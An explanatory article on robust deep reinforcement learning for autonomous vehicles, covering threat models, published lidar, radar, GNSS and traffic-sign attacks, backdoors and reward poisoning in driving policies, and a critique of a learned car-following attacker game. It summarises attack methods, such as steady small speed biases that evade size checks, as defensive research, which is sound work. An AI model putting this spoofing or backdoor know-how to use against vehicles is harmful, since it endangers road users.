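# Robust deep reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles under attack, and its extension to ships and port machinery

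## Learned vehicle controllers and how they can be disturbed or attacked

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. On a vehicle, the trained network is a controller that turns sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking, using a rule it learned rather than one an engineer wrote. Carmakers and robotaxi companies use DRL for road vehicles, and researchers apply it to ships.

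A learned controller acts on whatever data its sensors and radio links deliver. Rain, dirt and electronic noise corrupt those data, and an attacker may falsify them. In either case, a small error can lead the controller to choose a bad action, which sometimes causes a crash. Research on robust deep reinforcement learning aims to train controllers that tolerate wrong inputs, to prove limits on the damage those inputs can cause, and to catch a bad action before the vehicle carries it out.

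### A car that keeps its distance

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to repeatedly decide how hard a car should accelerate or brake as it follows another on the I-24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to save fuel by smoothing out stop-and-go waves, and their controller is small enough to describe almost completely.

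The *state* is the true condition of the car and its surroundings at one moment, including the position and speed of every nearby vehicle. The *observation* is the part that reaches the controller. Here it consists of the car's own speed, now and over the last half second, the speed of the car ahead (the leader), the bumper-to-bumper gap, two limits on that gap, and target speeds for the road up to a kilometre ahead. Observation and state differ even in normal operation, because the traffic data used to set the target speeds arrive about three minutes late. The *action* is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. The *policy* is the trained rule that turns the observation into the action, here a network with four hidden layers of 64 units each.

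Each action earns a *reward*, a number that scores the moment. Lichtlé and colleagues built theirs entirely out of penalties:

reward = − 0.06 × (average fuel use of the car and the 24 vehicles behind it) − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 (if the gap is outside its limits) − 0.005 × (gap ÷ speed)

Full braking therefore carries a penalty of 0.18, a two-second following distance 0.01, and a gap outside the limits 0.6. The 0.6 penalty does not apply at very short gaps or near standstill. Without the gap terms, a car could save fuel and ride smoothly by stopping.

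Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come. *Discounting* multiplies later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Lichtlé and colleagues set γ to 0.999, with one decision per second and training runs of 50 seconds, so a penalty at the end of a run still counts for 95 per cent of its full value. With γ at 0.9 it would count for about half a per cent, and easing off early for a distant jam would add almost nothing to the return.

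The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the car keeps following its current policy. A ten-metre gap at highway speed has a low value because hard braking probably lies ahead. The *action-value function*, written Q, gives the expected return if the car takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. In the I-24 work, a second network estimated the value, partly from information available only in the simulator, such as the fuel burned so far. That network was needed only during training, because the car on the road uses only the policy.

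Three training algorithms recur in the research. Q-learning estimates Q for each available action and picks the highest, which suits a short list of actions such as "brake, hold, accelerate". Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lichtlé and colleagues used, adjusts the policy directly towards actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy and two estimates of Q on stored experience, and adds a bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed around 100 studies that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. More than 80 per cent of the studies used methods like these, which learn from experience without first building a model of how traffic responds.

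The reward above does not depend on whether the reported gap matches the real one. The policy learned to act on the readings the simulator supplied.

### Where the learned part sits

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) divides self-driving into three stages. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects, distances and speeds. Planning chooses a route, a manoeuvre and a path. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A learned policy usually does some of the planning. It may choose a manoeuvre such as "change lane", which a fixed sequence of commands then carries out, or it may control the vehicle's motion more directly. The I-24 controller, for example, takes in a speed and a gap and outputs an acceleration.

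End-to-end driving replaces the separate stages with one system, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving. It is attractive because separate stages pass their mistakes on to later ones, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes as error accumulation across interfaces. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "end-to-end" once meant a network that went straight from camera to steering, but now covers systems that contain maps, object lists and even safety filters, as long as training adapts their parts to the final driving task.

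The controller's design affects the form an attack takes. In a staged vehicle, a false leader speed enters the policy as one number with a physical meaning, and another component can compare it with a second sensor. An end-to-end policy may instead take in a whole camera image, made up of thousands of values that mean little individually. Demontis and colleagues warn that blurring the boundaries between the old modules exposes an attack surface that runs across them. The robotaxi company Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that decisions in a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand, and it describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

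### Present use on the road

Reinforcement learning is now part of several systems on public roads, but the trial and error mostly happens in simulation because, as Xu and colleagues note, experimenting in real traffic is unsafe. They find that the method mainly refines a policy that has already learned to drive. That policy usually comes from imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human driving. Guan and colleagues judge reinforcement learning to be less dominant than imitation learning, and most useful for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the policy's own mistakes.

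Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that receives rewards and penalties in a simulator, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. By August 2026, Waymo's vehicles had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver. The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) announced in April that its R7 model had entered mass production after reinforcement learning inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will unfold. More than 800,000 vehicles carry Momenta's systems, a total that is not limited to R7.

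Tesla upgraded the reinforcement learning stage of training for its supervised driving system, according to its August 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026). The next major version began to reach early-access customers in November. Tesla, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), says it upgraded every part of an "end-to-end driving network". The system had 1.7 million paying customers by early December, according to Tesla's chief executive in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

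Research vehicles are fewer and often slower. The policy in *DriveZero* (2026) learned without human demonstrations and has driven a small fleet, including on a crowded city road, with conventional modules supplying the objects, map and goal points. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) moved a policy from simulation to a real car, where a safety layer limited the speed to 15 km/h in the first tests. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used rewards to refine a model that reasons about the scene before it acts, and the model was demonstrated on a vehicle. The I-24 work used more vehicles. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controllers that ran on 100 vehicles there in November 2022. These are still exceptions, as Delavari and colleagues found in 2025 that most studies of deep reinforcement learning for driving had not gone beyond simulation.

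### Safety, robustness and security

Writers on learned driving often conflate safety, robustness and security. *Safety*, in the narrow sense, means that the vehicle avoids harm when its sensors work and nobody interferes. *Robustness* means that it keeps performing acceptably under disturbances not aimed at it, such as noise, wind, a slippery road or an unexpected lane change. *Security* means that it withstands an attacker who chooses which errors to introduce, observes their effects and adapts.

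The I-24 controller shows how different safety and robustness can be. For safety, Lichtlé and colleagues put a failsafe after the network. It computes a time to collision from the gap and the two cars' speeds, slightly overstating the controlled car's own speed, and brakes at the maximum permitted rate if that time falls to six seconds or less. When both cars travel at 30 metres per second, this guarantees a gap of 30 metres. To test robustness, the team added drivers who cut in and out, and separately removed the information about traffic ahead. The controller still smoothed the traffic, though less well with the lane changes.

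The published failsafe formula is sound for its intended purpose, but it assumes an accurate reading of the leader's speed, which an attacker might falsify. If the leader is travelling at 30 metres per second and the reading is 32, the failsafe does not brake until the gap has shrunk to 18 metres. If the reading is 35 or more, it does not brake at all while the car holds 30.

The aims also require different evidence. Waymo's report of a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, compared with human drivers, is strong evidence of safety in ordinary traffic. It is also evidence of robustness, since ordinary traffic includes bad weather and erratic drivers. It cannot establish security, because an attacker looks for situations that do not occur in ordinary driving. Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018) raised this problem early in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security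 and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. They criticised existing work for often assuming that an attacker's behaviour is fixed, and modelled car-following as a game against an attacker who adapts.

### Why random noise is a weak test

A small calculation shows what changes when an attacker chooses the error in a speed reading. It uses General Motors' first car-following rule, a simple one that Ferdowsi and colleagues also use. Ten times a second, the following car moves its speed a tenth of the way towards the leader's reported speed. Both cars start at 25 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the leader's speed stays constant. Every reading of the leader's speed is wrong by exactly 0.5 metres per second, or 2 per cent.

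In one case, each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the other, an attacker makes every reading too high.

| Time elapsed | Typical change in the gap, random signs (one standard deviation) | Loss of gap, every reading too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.8 m | 14.5 m |
| 60 seconds | 1.2 m | 29.5 m |

The attacker's errors add up instead of mostly cancelling as random errors do. As a result, the following car settles at 25.5 metres per second, the gap closes by half a metre every second, and the cars touch after 61 seconds. No single false reading is larger than the noise, so checking the size of each reading would not reveal the attack. Random noise could produce the same run of 600 high readings, but the chance is less than one in 10¹⁸⁰, so no amount of testing with random noise would reveal this failure.

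The crash depends on this rule ignoring the gap. A rule that also corrected for the measured gap would settle at a shorter distance instead of closing it entirely. The I-24 failsafe would step in at about 26 metres if the gap reading was correct. The harm that an error of a given size can do therefore depends on the policy and on which readings the attacker can alter.

Errors can add up across inputs as well as over time. Suppose an action depends on a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If every pixel has a small error of the same size but random sign, the combined effect is typically about 100 times that of one error, the square root of 10,000. If an attacker matches the sign of each error to the sign of its weight, the combined effect is 10,000 times that of one error. For small changes, a real network often behaves much like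 a weighted sum, so an alteration too faint for a person to notice can change the output greatly.

Adding random noise during training, a common and easy precaution, therefore prepares a policy for the conditions in the left-hand column of the table but not necessarily for those in the right. Some experimental evidence supports going further. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes tests on a scaled-down road in which noise during training cut travel time through a roundabout by 5 per cent. Chalaki and colleagues later added an adversary to the training, and their policy outperformed the one trained on noise. Those tests examined the transfer from simulation to physical vehicles, with disturbances but no live attacker, so they provide only indirect evidence about security.

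## Setting out what an attacker can change on a road vehicle

To test a controller against more than random noise, a designer first has to describe an attacker. This description, called the *threat model*, states what the attacker wants and knows, when the attack happens, and which data or commands the attacker can alter, by how much, for how long and how often. A controller may cope with a false radar reading and still fail when its satellite position is wrong, so nobody can check a claim of robustness that leaves out the threat model.

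### Goal, knowledge and timing

Demontis and colleagues surveyed 86 studies and classify attacks by the damage the attacker intends. An attack on *integrity* makes the policy behave in ways its designers did not intend, such as steering the wrong way in a turn. An attack on *availability* stops the policy from working or from learning its task. An attack on *privacy* extracts information, for example by observing a vehicle's actions and training a copy of its policy. They found only one study of such copying, but an attacker could also use a copy to test an integrity attack in private.

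Most integrity attacks on trained policies are designed to minimize the return, which is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to harm. The reward for the I-24 controller has no term for a collision, so an attack that wastes fuel could lower the reward much more than one that causes a crash. A threat model for the road should therefore specify a physical event, such as a collision, a lane departure or a needless stop. Some attackers want none of these events. In one study that Demontis and colleagues describe, vehicles report their presence more than once to a learned traffic-signal controller to shorten their own journeys.

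Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the policy's internal weights. An outsider rarely has this access, but assuming it helps a designer estimate the worst case. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the observations but not the training algorithm. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only watch the system from outside. Black-box attackers often train a substitute model, prepare an attack on it and rely on the attack *transferring* to the real target. Only a minority of the attacks in the survey work in realistic black-box conditions.

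An attack can take place during training or operation. During operation, the attacker has little time because a false input computed for one traffic situation may be useless a moment later. Some researchers avoid this problem by preparing a single alteration that works across many situations. Demontis and colleagues list 14 attacks on driving tasks, 11 of which take place during operation. Most of the 14 target end-to-end systems, and most of the evidence comes from simulators.

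### Channels and the defences that fit them

During operation, an attacker can alter the vehicle's surroundings, its sensor readings, the messages it receives or the commands sent to its actuators (steering, throttle and brakes). An attacker with access to training can also alter the reward.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and traces how a sensor error passes through detection, tracking, prediction and planning before it changes a vehicle's motion. It rates errors by precision (how closely the attacker controls the error) and continuity (how reliably the error persists from one sensor frame to the next). The table below draws on this survey and the one by Demontis and colleagues. *Fusion* means combining data from several sensors into one estimate.

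| Channel | Possible effect | Main limits on the attacker | Defence family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Missed, misread or invented objects and signs | Lighting, distance, viewing angle | Robust training, checks over time and against the scene, fusion |
| Lidar | Ghost or missing objects, wrong estimate of the vehicle's own position | Aim, range, security features of newer sensors | Random pulse timing, pulse fingerprinting, fusion |
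| Radar | Ghost, missing or displaced objects, false speeds | Distance, need for precise control | Randomised signals, checks for plausible motion, fusion |
| GNSS | False position, speed or time | Precision of metres at best, other position sensors | Authenticated signals, several receivers, comparison with motion sensors |
| Messages from other vehicles | False positions and speeds, vehicles that do not exist | Access to a sender or to its GNSS reception | Comparison with own sensors and with other vehicles' reports |
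| Actuators | Motion that differs from the chosen action | Access to the vehicle's internal systems | Training with altered actions, monitoring of commands and motion |
| Reward and training data | A bad policy, or one with a hidden trigger | Access to training | Screening of data, inspection and repair of the trained policy |

Sensor fusion appears in several rows because an object erased from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. But Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion. Success rates from the other 55 may overstate the danger to a car with several sensors. Fusion did not stop one GPS attack in the survey, which made a vehicle leave the road by exploiting moments when the satellite reading outweighed the other sensor readings in the position estimate.

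Research on sensors and on learned policies has developed largely separately. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving, while Demontis and colleagues leave attacks that target only perception to other surveys. None of the physical experiments described next tested a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. They show which false inputs such a policy might receive, but not how it would respond.

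### Lidar on a moving car

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker's laser can add points where there is no object or remove a real object's points. Earlier physical tests reached vehicle speeds of at most 5 km/h and ranges of at most 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, raised these limits to 60 km/h and about 110 metres.

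The team tested the attack on a closed private road. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane, with the attack equipment at the roadside ten metres from the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and recorded how often the attack hid the pedestrian from object-detection software. One of the lidars, the AT128, can recognise its own pulses, a feature called *pulse fingerprinting*. The table gives the results at 60 km/h, next to how often the software missed the pedestrian with no attack.

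| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, hidden under attack | Livox Horizon, missed without attack | AT128, hidden under attack | AT128, missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

With the Livox Horizon, the attack almost always hid the pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs that distance to brake, plus 17 metres for each second of reaction time. The AT128 figures are weaker evidence because, between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack. The attack did remove the early warning, since it hid the pedestrian completely from 70 metres down to 40, a distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds.

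Speed made little difference to either attack. To test whether hiding an object causes a crash, the team used another vehicle, driven by the open-source software Autoware. At 5 km/h it hit an inflatable car, though without the attack it had stopped seven metres short. At 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. That vehicle carried an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern, and the random pulse timing in newer models defeats the method used to create the wall. The study did not test a self-driving vehicle at 60 km/h, so a high-speed crash is an inference from the two sets of tests, though a reasonable one for a car that relies mainly on lidar.

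The equipment tracked one lidar at a known height on a straight, flat road. Sato and colleagues also point out that attacks which erase objects leave a distinctive random pattern of points, so a vehicle could recognise that its lidar was unreliable and slow down. The later *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) studies both attack and detection.

Attackers can disturb a lidar with electromagnetic interference as well as with lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used such interference to hide a chosen target from a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack worked both from the roadside and from a car following close behind. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) misled a lidar-equipped robot about its position during a long drive. With such an error, a vehicle could detect every nearby object correctly and still follow its planned path in the wrong place.

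### Radar and satellite navigation

Radar is especially important for following another car because it measures both distance and relative speed. These readings can be checked against each other: if the measured gap shrinks by two metres in a second, the measured closing speed should be about two metres per second. Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built hardware that falsified both readings together, so that they remained consistent with the physics of vehicle motion. The radar under attack reported a vehicle ahead making an emergency stop in one demonstration and speeding up in another. Comparing distance and speed within that radar would not have revealed the attack, but a camera or a second radar might have.

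Komissarov's attack produced false objects. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) showed in *MadRadar* that an attacker who does not know a radar's settings in advance can estimate them while it runs. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), their system can add a false object, remove a real one or make a real one appear to move. The survey also describes mmSpoof, an attack that worked on commercial car radars in motion at more than 100 metres. Keeping a radar's settings secret is therefore a weak defence, although the attacker still needs a strong enough signal at the right moment.

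The most direct evidence on satellite navigation concerns the messages that vehicles broadcast to one another and to roadside equipment. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) exposed a commercial in-vehicle unit to false GPS signals for journeys at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. The unit put the false position and speed into its messages, and a commercial roadside unit accepted them without raising an alarm. A digital signature would not have revealed the false data, because it confirms only who sent a message.

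The false journeys were so crude that a simple limit on acceleration would have exposed them. Their reported acceleration came close to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Such a limit would still miss an error that grew slowly. The lack of any alarm is therefore a serious finding about the equipment, but it is little evidence of how well a vehicle with basic checks would do. The tests ended at the roadside unit's display and did not include a car that drove according to the messages.

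*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) simulates subtler attacks by altering the GNSS coordinates in recorded drives so that a stationary car seemed to drift about 20 metres north, or a moving car seemed frozen in place. The proposed defence relies on the camera and the car's own sensors, which contradict the false positions in both cases. Because the attacks were edits to recorded data, they do not show how easily someone could produce them over the air.

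### Stickers on traffic signs

Researchers have known for years that stickers or altered posters can stop a neural network from recognising a traffic sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether the published attacks work on commercial cars. They took three methods designed to hide a sign, prepared each one on two substitute models and tried them on four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Some cars recognise only stop signs or only speed limits, which left 30 combinations of method, substitute, car and sign. The team ran each combination three times at 5 mph, in sunshine on the roof of a car park.

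Twenty-eight of the thirty combinations failed every time. The other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Applying the academic figures to commercial cars would therefore have overestimated the danger to most of them and underestimated it for the stop-sign recognition of that one model.

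The way the cars use what they detect is part of the explanation. Three of the four kept a sign in memory until they drove past its location, even when the team had shown it for one to three seconds and then hidden it for 20 to 60 seconds. An attacker trying to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, but needs to succeed only once to plant a false one.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign must succeed all 20 times, so with a 90 per cent chance each time it succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. An attack that plants a false sign needs to succeed only once, so with just a 10 per cent chance each time it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Real camera frames are not independent, so the gap is usually smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into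 account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The commercial tests covered only hiding, so they did not measure how well those cars resist false signs.

### From epsilon to metres

Papers on learned policies seldom describe an attack in terms of stickers or lasers. They usually allow any change to the observation up to a perturbation bound, epsilon (ε). If oᵢ is the true value of input i and õᵢ is the value that reaches the policy, a common rule is

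|õᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

The inputs are normally scaled to similar sizes before they enter the network, so ε has no physical unit. To recover the unit, multiply ε by the scale of each input. If a policy receives distance divided by 200 metres and speed divided by 15 metres per second, then ε = 0.05 permits errors of

0.05 × 200 = 10 metres and 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 metres per second.

The method of scaling matters as much as the number. The same ε means different things for a gap that ranges from 0 to 200 metres:

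| How the gap enters the network | Error permitted by ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Divided by 200 m | 10 m |
| Mapped from 0–200 m onto −1 to 1 | 5 m |
| Centred on its average and divided by a standard deviation of 20 m | 1 m |

Two papers that report robustness at 0.05 may therefore allow attacks that differ tenfold in size, and readers cannot tell unless both papers state the scaling.

Even when the scaling is known, a single bound treats the channels unevenly. For a car at 30 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, an error of 10 metres is a third of the gap, while an error of 0.75 metres per second is 2.5 per cent of the speed. For a camera with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 allows every pixel to change by about 13 of its 255 steps. A sticker instead changes a few pixels as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest unchanged.

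The rule also ignores the links between readings. It lets the gap error jump from −10 to +10 metres between two readings a tenth of a second apart, as though the leader had pulled away at 200 metres per second. An attacker who wants to pass a check for plausible motion has much less freedom. If they overstate the leader's speed by 0.75 metres per second, they must also overstate the gap by a further 0.75 metres every second, and the gap error reaches its 10-metre limit after about 13 seconds. The attacker must then correct the speed or let the speed and gap readings become inconsistent.

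In other respects the rule is too strict. Suppose the policy receives a distance of 200 metres whenever the road ahead is clear. Hiding an object 20 metres away then changes that input by 180 metres, or ε = 0.9, which is 18 times the bound in the example. The 20-metre GNSS drift would change it by 0.1 if the policy calculated the gap from broadcast positions. A policy that withstands every error up to 0.05 may be well protected against small errors that build up over time but still have no protection against the attack Sato and colleagues demonstrated.

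Using one bound for every channel simplifies the mathematics but is unrealistic for a vehicle. A better threat model sets a limit for each channel in physical units, limits how fast the error can change, and lists sudden events separately: a missing object, a phantom object, and a frozen position.

### How long and how often

How long an error lasts can matter more than how large it is. Many vehicles smooth their readings over time, so a brief error may have no effect on how they drive. Zhang and colleagues note that hiding an object takes sustained interference because tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection.

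Geometry limits how long an attack can last. A car travelling at 60 km/h takes 6.6 seconds to cover the 110 metres over which the roadside lidar attack worked. In that time, the small speed errors in the earlier car-following calculation would reduce the gap between the cars by less than three metres. A roadside attacker therefore has to cause a large error quickly, while one who follows the car or controls a source of messages has time for a small error to build up.

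A threat model can express this as a limit on the number of time steps in which the observation may be false and the number of channels that may be false at once. The second limit often decides whether sensor fusion works. The camera provides an independent check if an attacker can alter only the radar, but if the attacker can alter both, their agreement is little evidence that either is correct. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that succeeds against one car in a hundred is a small risk to a single driver but a serious one beside a busy road, where it can be tried on many cars.

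### Poisoning and backdoors

Everything so far assumes a policy trained on clean data. *Poisoning* corrupts the training itself, through the observations, the simulated environment or the reward. In its simplest form, it produces a policy that drives badly. Duckietown, an open-source platform for robotics teaching and research, describes experiments by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir with a simulated lane-following robot trained by PPO. Small changes to its camera images led it to drive in circles, and tampering with the reward led it to drive the wrong way along the road. Ordinary testing would reveal either failure before anyone put the policy in a vehicle.

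A *backdoor* is harder to find because the policy drives normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that behaves unpredictably only when a stop sign carries a yellow sticker. The trigger can also be an ordinary traffic situation. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) studied learned controllers meant to relieve congestion. According to Demontis and colleagues, the trigger was a combination of the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and it caused a traffic jam or a crash. An attacker could set it off by driving in a certain way. Another study in the survey corrupted only 10 to 20 per cent of the training samples to plant triggers that can arise in normal operation.

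Defences against false sensor data do not address such a backdoor, because the data that trigger it can be true. The nearby cars really are at those positions and speeds, so the radar, camera and messages all agree. A certified bound does not help either. It proves that a small change in the observation changes the action only slightly, but a policy can meet that condition and still choose the same dangerous action for every observation near the trigger. Adversarial training also fails if the attacker controls the reward, because the policy then learns to pursue the attacker's aim robustly.

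Defenders have to control the training data, the simulator and the reward, and run tests that search for unusual combinations of ordinary conditions. Demontis and colleagues report that retraining a suspect policy on clean data has proved insufficient. A safety filter with its own trustworthy sensors could still block a collision, whatever the policy had learned. It would help less against a backdoor that caused a traffic jam, because each car in the jam might be driving slowly and safely.

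## Learning which sensors to trust in car-following

A car that follows another usually has several sources for the leader's speed. An attacker may be able to falsify only some of them, in which case the car could drive safely using the rest if it could identify them. In 2018, Ferdowsi and colleagues tried to teach a car which sources to trust through a car-following game against an attacker that also learns. The game is small enough to check by hand, and doing so changes how its results should be interpreted.

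### Four readings and one attacker

The following car uses the General Motors rule from the first section, which ignores the gap and sets the car's acceleration:

dv/dt = λ(v̂ − v)

Here v is the car's own speed, v̂ is its estimate of the leader's speed, and λ (lambda) is a reaction rate. If λ is 1 per second and v̂ is 2 metres per second higher than v, the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared.

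The estimate combines four readings of the leader's speed, from a camera, a radar, a beacon (a radio message in which the leader reports its own speed) and a roadside sensor:

v̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

The z's are the readings and the w's are their weights. The speed rule stays fixed, and the car learns only the weights.

The attacker adds a false amount to each reading, up to a cap. The caps are 0.5 metres per second for the camera, 1 for the radar, 1 for the beacon and 1.5 for the roadside sensor, assuming that Ferdowsi and colleagues list the caps in the same order as the sensors. If the beacon has a weight of 0.4 and the attacker adds 1 metre per second to its reading, the estimate rises by 0.4 metres per second.

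The payoff at each step is the squared gap error:

R = (actual gap − safe gap)²

The attacker acts to increase R and the car acts to reduce it. One side's gain is the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. Because of the squaring, a gap 10 metres too long counts as much as one 10 metres too short, although the long gap wastes road space and the short one risks a collision.

### How much of the past matters

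Each player needs some memory, because earlier false readings still affect the car's present speed. To find out how much, Ferdowsi and colleagues rewrite the speed rule for readings that arrive every T seconds:

next speed = λT × v̂ + (1 − λT) × present speed

The present speed came from the same formula one step earlier, so it depends on an older estimate and an older speed, and so on back in time. An estimate from l steps ago has the weight λT(1 − λT)ˡ. If λT is 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The weights shrink toward zero as long as λT lies between 0 and 2.

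After n steps, the influence of the starting speed has shrunk by a factor of |1 − λT|ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small number ε and taking logarithms gives the memory window:

n = log(ε) ÷ log(|1 − λT|), rounded up

Here ε is a cut-off for old data, not the perturbation bound of the previous section. For λ = 1 and ε = 0.001, Ferdowsi and colleagues report a window of 66 steps, or 6.6 seconds. They give the sampling period as T = 1, but then 1 − λT is zero and its logarithm is undefined. A car with that setting would use only the latest estimate. Their figures fit T = 0.1, since log(0.001) ÷ log(0.9) is 65.6. The window would be much longer for a ship, which responds more slowly.

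The window applies to speed but not to the gap. Suppose the speed estimate was 0.5 metres per second too high for ten seconds, and the error ended a minute ago. The car's speed has recovered, but the gap is still 5 metres too short. The players therefore also need to know the gap error, so Ferdowsi and colleagues include it in each player's observations.

### Two learners

Both players use Q-learning with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from step to step and learns what to keep. Both networks receive the recent gap errors. The car's network also receives the weights it recently gave to its sensors, and the attacker's network receives its own recent injections. Neither player sees the other's actions.

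At each step, both players act simultaneously, usually picking the action with the highest estimated Q and occasionally picking one at random. They then store the result and train on a randomly chosen past step. Q-learning suits a short list of actions, as the first section explained, but the weights and injections here can take any value within a range. Ferdowsi and colleagues do not explain how they find the best action in that range.

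The car's reward is the negative of the true gap error, so a car that keeps learning in traffic would need a gap measurement that the attacker cannot falsify. Such a measurement is available under the attack model because the attacker can alter only the four speed readings.

### Reported results

In the first simulation, the attacker could falsify only the beacon. The beacon was the least noisy of the four sources, so a weighting based on noise alone would have favoured it. The car instead moved weight to the other sensors. The gap error grew at first but fell to zero within 100 seconds.

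In the second simulation, the attacker could falsify all four readings. The squared gap error rose abruptly in the first ten seconds and then stayed almost constant, with the gap about 10 metres from its safe value. Ferdowsi and colleagues also compared their method with fixed weights from a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine noisy measurements. Those weights accounted for each sensor's noise level but not for an attacker, and the final gap error was larger than with their method.

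The first simulation is the better evidence for learned weighting, because the car learned which sensor was under attack only from the effect on the gap. However, taking the median of the four readings might have done as well. The median also resists a false value in one reading and needs no training, but the comparison did not include it.

### A steady push does more damage

The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose the attacker adds a constant 0.5 metres per second to all four readings, which is within every cap. Because the weights add up to one, the estimate is too high by exactly 0.5 metres per second, whatever weights the car chooses. The car closes in as it did in the first section's calculation, and after 100 seconds the gap is 49.5 metres too short. If the attacker pushes each reading to its own cap and no weight is negative, the estimate is too high by at least 0.5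 metres per second.

The paper's equations give the same answer. In equation 23, the gap error is λT² times a double sum of past estimation errors. With T = 0.1, the inner sum is about 10 and the outer sum runs over 1,000 steps, so the gap error is 0.01 × 10 × 1,000 × 0.5, or 50 metres before a small correction for the start. Equation 24 defines the deviation separately and omits the factor λT², so its values are in metres only if that factor equals one.

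Equation 25 is meant to update the deviation one step at a time, but its time index stops advancing once the memory window is full. Read literally, the equation means that injections and choices of weights after 6.6 seconds have no effect on the gap. This may be only a misprint, but if the simulation used the equation as printed, its later results provide little evidence about the contest between the players.

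A reported error of 10 metres is therefore far below what a very simple attack achieves. The learned attacker's strategy was not a *best response*, meaning a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. Once the error in the gap reached 10 metres, pushing steadily in the same direction would have added another 45 metres over the remaining 90 seconds. For the gap error to stay flat, the mistakes in the speed estimate must have averaged roughly zero. Yet Ferdowsi and colleagues report injections close to the caps, so either the injections kept changing sign or the weights cancelled them out, which is possible because the game allows negative weights.

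The same reasoning applies to the other results. When only the beacon was under attack, giving it no weight would have stopped the gap error from growing but would not have removed the existing error. For the gap to recover, the estimate had to err in the opposite direction for a while, which would have required negative weights under a steady push. The Kalman weights led to a constant gap error, but under a steady push on all four readings, any fixed weights would have let the error grow throughout the attack. The learner did better than a defence that ignored attackers, but the attacker it faced had not learned to attack well.

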